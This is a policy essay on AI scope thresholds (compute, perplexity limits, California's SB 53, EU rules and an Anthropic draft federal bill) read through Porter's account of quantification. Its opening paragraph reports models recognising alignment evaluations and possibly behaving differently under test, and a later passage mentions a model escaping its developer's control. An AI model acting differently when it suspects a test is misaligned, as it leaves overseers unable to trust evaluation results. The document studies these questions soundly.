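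Models also increasingly recognise tests aimed directly at dangerous behaviour, which makes the results harder to interpret. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but if it behaves differently, its score may be a poor guide to its conduct outside the test.

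Tying legal duties to a benchmark score would also change developers' incentives. Developers normally gain from high scores, and critics worry that they train on the test questions. If scoring above a threshold brought costly duties, a developer would gain from scoring just below it, and could do so by giving the model less time or fewer tools. Regulators would then have to specify how hard the tester must try to get a high score.

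### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that is harder to exhaust. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over all T tokens:

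L = −(1/T) × Σ log p

Perplexity is e^L when L is computed with natural logarithms, and lower values mean better prediction. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, L would be about 0.69 and the perplexity would be 2.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure of capability because it reflects improvements in efficiency as well as in scale.

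Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a stated milestone. This industry commitment would be far more demanding than a compute threshold, because reaching a limit would stop development, while reaching a compute threshold starts an examination. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "transformative capabilities" to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, and adding, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Like 10^26, the loss figure marks a level at which capabilities may be unfamiliar and is not tied to a particular danger.

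Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures. These figures for OpenAI's models, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much that can matter:

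| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the pattern held for years, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses.

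Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit could change the number by training differently or formatting the evaluation differently, and that they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

A model's average log-loss per token depends partly on how a company's software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total log-loss on a passage is 900. If the software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.90. If it divides the same passage into 1,300, the average falls to 0.69, within Pachocki's window, although the model predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim raises this problem because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Regulators could address it by averaging over characters instead and using a shared set of texts.

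Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, so it would comply with any minimum perplexity requirement. That trick would be easy to spot, but they expect subtler ones.

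Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Loss tracked capability fairly well while developers were trying to improve both. Under a limit on loss, they would look for ways to raise capability without changing loss, so the past relationship would no longer be a guide. This can happen without anyone cheating. A compute threshold similarly rewards a company for finding a more efficient algorithm, which it already wanted to do.

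Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because it would slow development and developers could amend it as problems appeared. They worry more about the unused improvements that would accumulate under the limit, which anyone who broke the agreement or stole the methods could use. They also doubt that a definition could settle every case of gaming, since a company might have good reasons to change its tokens or its training objective. They propose that technical auditors read the training algorithms and data, so someone would have to judge whether a company had gamed the measure.

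## Whether distrust of regulators explains the fixed numbers

People who study data science have drawn on Porter, but nobody seems to have applied his argument to compute thresholds. The nearest application is *Trust in Data Science* (2020), a study of how companies run data science projects. It borrows Porter's idea that quantification is a way of deciding "without seeming to decide", and adds that numbers need interpretation, so people have to build trust in them through standards and professional work. The comparison with AI law below is this report's own and draws on committee analyses, lobbying letters and press reports.

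### California takes away the power to adjust

If Porter is right, numbers should be most rigid where outsiders doubt officials' judgement. California is the best place to check this because its legislators tried three ways of deciding who could change the law's scope and left a written record.

The 2024 bill SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update the law's scope by regulation. One clause would also have covered any model likely to perform as well, on commonly used benchmarks, as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In a letter opposing the bill, an industry coalition including the software trade association SIIA (2024) complained of "little to no certainty" about what this meant in practice. The clause could have covered dangerous models that the compute threshold left out, but only if someone judged which benchmarks mattered.

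Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. Meeting those objections would have required more judgement about particular models and uses.

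The first versions of SB 53 left the regulator some discretion. Under the text that the California Assembly committee analysed in July 2025, the state's Attorney General could revise the definition of a "large developer" by regulation from 2027, and could add criteria based on capability or money to the compute threshold. The Attorney General had to consult industry and academics, and could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. Covering a small company with a dangerous model would have required new legislation. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the power in a letter reproduced by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), arguing that it followed the state's expert working group, which wanted adaptable thresholds.

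On 5 September 2025 amendments removed the power.

| Version | Compute threshold | Money test | Who could change the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | A new state board, by regulation |
| SB 53, July 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $100 million | The Attorney General, by regulation |
| SB 53 as enacted | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | Only the legislature, after yearly recommendations |

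It is hard to tell who asked for the change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists it among amendments made "to address opposition concerns", but names no one. At the committee's hearing on 11 September, transcribed by CalMatters (2025), the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the amendments came from intensive work with stakeholders "including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, also described negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders. The request probably came from industry, the Governor's office or both. Neither Wiener nor Billen gave a reason for this particular amendment.

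The industry letters do show distrust of officials' judgement, but in objections to other parts of the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". The California Chamber of Commerce and two allied groups wanted a "brightline threshold" for what whistleblowers could report. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that the bill's definitions "do not create a measurable threshold". Yet its letter mentions the Attorney General's power in one neutral sentence.

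This is decent evidence for Porter's account. Companies said they distrusted open-ended judgement, and officials then lost some discretion in a negotiation with opponents of the bill. But the same amendments dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so opponents may have been weakening the bill wherever they could. As an elected official, the Attorney General also has a better claim to public trust than the officials Porter usually has in mind.

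### Discretion in Brussels and Washington

EU legislators were regulating many of the same companies but gave officials more discretion. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and it can exempt one trained with more. California's working group cited this flexibility with approval, and SB 53 drew on the EU Act, but the final law doesn't let any official do either.

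Procedure may explain some of the difference. The Commission must use listed criteria when it designates a smaller model, and providers bear the burden of proof above the threshold. These rules protect the Commission enough that it can exercise some judgement. But it is still open to challenge, as French and German pressure to raise the threshold shows, and the EU fits Porter's account less well than California does.

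The US federal government used no public numerical threshold in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

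Distrust can only produce a rule if the people who distrust officials can make them explain their decisions. Railroads and power companies could question the Army engineers in congressional hearings. A company that receives an export-control order, or negotiates under a confidential framework, has much less opportunity to question officials. This may explain the apparent counterexample, in which federal officials made contentious decisions about rich companies with good lawyers but published no threshold to defend themselves.

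I think this rescues Porter's explanation, but it also lets anyone explain away a missing number by saying that the officials concerned did not have to justify themselves. The revised explanation is therefore useful only if it makes a prediction we can check. It predicts that the department should start to publish fixed criteria if courts or congressional committees make it defend individual decisions. If the department keeps deciding case by case under that pressure, the federal example counts against Porter.

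### What the experts asked for

Porter would also expect experts with high standing to want room for judgement, but many of the researchers who have studied training compute most closely want a threshold. Heim and Koessler defend one on practical grounds, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to sort models. Nobody imposed the rule on these researchers, and it doesn't restrict their own decisions, so their support is better evidence that convenience explains the fixed numbers than that distrust does.

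The California working group was less enthusiastic about compute thresholds. Its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, had about as much standing as any experts a state could assemble. They thought compute might work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply, "if training compute thresholds are used at all", and wanted policymakers to be able to replace the metric.

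The companies' own specialists most closely resemble the British actuaries who asked Parliament to rely on their character. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic praised this reliance on disclosure and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims.

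California uses a fixed number to decide which companies the law covers, and leaves the first judgement about danger to the companies' experts. Porter's contrast between trusted and suspected professions fits this well, except that the regulated companies keep the discretion and the state officials accept the rule.

### A threshold that outlasted its critics

The 10^26 threshold has remained in use despite much criticism. The 2024 industry coalition predicted that such thresholds would "become obsolete within a year". Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of its scope, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure.

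The duties attached to the number had become much lighter by then. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the dropped provisions, including mandatory shutdown capabilities, safety requirements before training, annual audits and penalties tied to the cost of compute. A crude threshold matters less when less depends on it, and that explanation doesn't involve distrust of regulators.

The critics' demands were also hard to reconcile. In the same letter that complained of subjective interpretation, the Chamber of Progress attacked a $100 million compute-cost threshold as "arbitrary" and asked for one based on capabilities, context and use. Applying such a test would take a lot of interpretation. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, but they also objected to vague terms. Legislators who tried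 to address both complaints would have had trouble finding a better option than a numerical threshold, even though the critics disliked it.

That is roughly what Porter describes, but nobody has yet offered the legislature a usable replacement for the 10^26 threshold. If the Department of Technology's first recommendations include a workable test of capability and legislators keep the threshold anyway, that will be stronger evidence for Porter's explanation.

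### The fight over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its scope threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. David Sacks objected that this would raise costs for smaller firms, although Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers.

Porter's history would lead one to expect the clash between Sacks's compute figures and Anthropic's. But arguments about counting have not replaced arguments about danger. At the SB 53 hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener what the worst scenario was and whether criminals would obey the law. Most criticism of Anthropic's draft also concerned something other than its compute threshold.

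### A second number, aimed at the government

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

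California's SB 53 uses the same two figures to define the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess and plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when officials may act. The draft's standard is also stricter, since it requires an imminent risk and SB 53 requires a "material" one.

The procedure would restrain officials further. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

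This is probably the clearest case in AI policy of distrust producing a numerical rule. Four months earlier, the same department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch". Hashim also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Anthropic proposed the rule to protect itself from officials, whereas officials in Porter's examples usually adopt rules to protect themselves from suspicion.

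The 50-death threshold would limit discretion less than it appears to, because nobody can calculate the deaths a model might contribute to the way a developer calculates training compute. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 1% chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths. The harm would be far above 50 deaths, and the expected number of deaths is 100, but the reported wording doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count. A judge would have to decide whether 1% was enough and whether the danger was imminent. The Business Software Alliance made a similar complaint about the same figures in SB 53, saying that a model's contribution to deaths or damage might be impossible to determine.

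Safety advocates had objections. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators, or for what makes a model safe. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that all this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

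Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. The promised revision answers part of the objection about state law, but does not change the 50-person test or the court's lack of deference.

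### Explanations that need no distrust

Fixed numbers are cheap to apply. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected its duties under the July version of SB 53 to require eight staff and about $2 million a year, a cost the department said it could not absorb. An office of eight could not examine every new model on its merits, even if the public trusted it.

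Numerical thresholds also exempt small companies. At an earlier hearing, Wiener gave this as the reason for both the compute threshold and the revenue test, saying, "Our goal in this Bill is not to sweep up startups," according to a CalMatters transcript. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise says that thresholds often exempt some firms to encourage innovation.

Numbers are also easy to bargain over because each side can move part of the way, which is much harder with a phrase like "unreasonable risk". While SB 53 was going through the legislature, the number of deaths or injuries that defined a catastrophe fell from 100 to 50, and the revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million. But the compute threshold stayed at 10^26 throughout, so bargaining doesn't explain that figure well.

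Together these reasons explain most of the decision to use compute, but they explain less well why California took away the power to change the threshold. An adjustable number is as easy to apply as a fixed one, and the Attorney General could not have extended the definition to startups anyway. Predictability explains a little of the change, since a company planning a training run would rather not face new regulations, although the legislature can change the law too. Distrust of officials is a better explanation, even though nobody involved gave it as the reason.

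### Starting scrutiny and settling a decision

The comparison with Porter is weakest on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Cost-benefit analysis was meant to settle whether a flood-control project could go ahead. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations may be perfectly safe, and under SB 53 its developer can keep training and selling it after meeting the reporting duties. The threshold is closer to a rule about which dams need a study.

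Officials need less protection from charges of bias when they only ask for a report. The pressure Porter describes should therefore be stronger later, when they have to grant an exemption, impose a fine or block a release. The EU's threshold is closer to such a decision than California's, because crossing it brings the full set of duties at once, but the Commission still judges separately whether a provider's safety work is good enough.

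Anthropic's 50-person test does apply at the point of decision, but applying it is difficult for technical as well as political reasons. The Army engineers could add up a dam's expected benefits and costs, although their opponents disputed the interest rate, but there is no accepted method for calculating how many deaths a new model is likely to cause.
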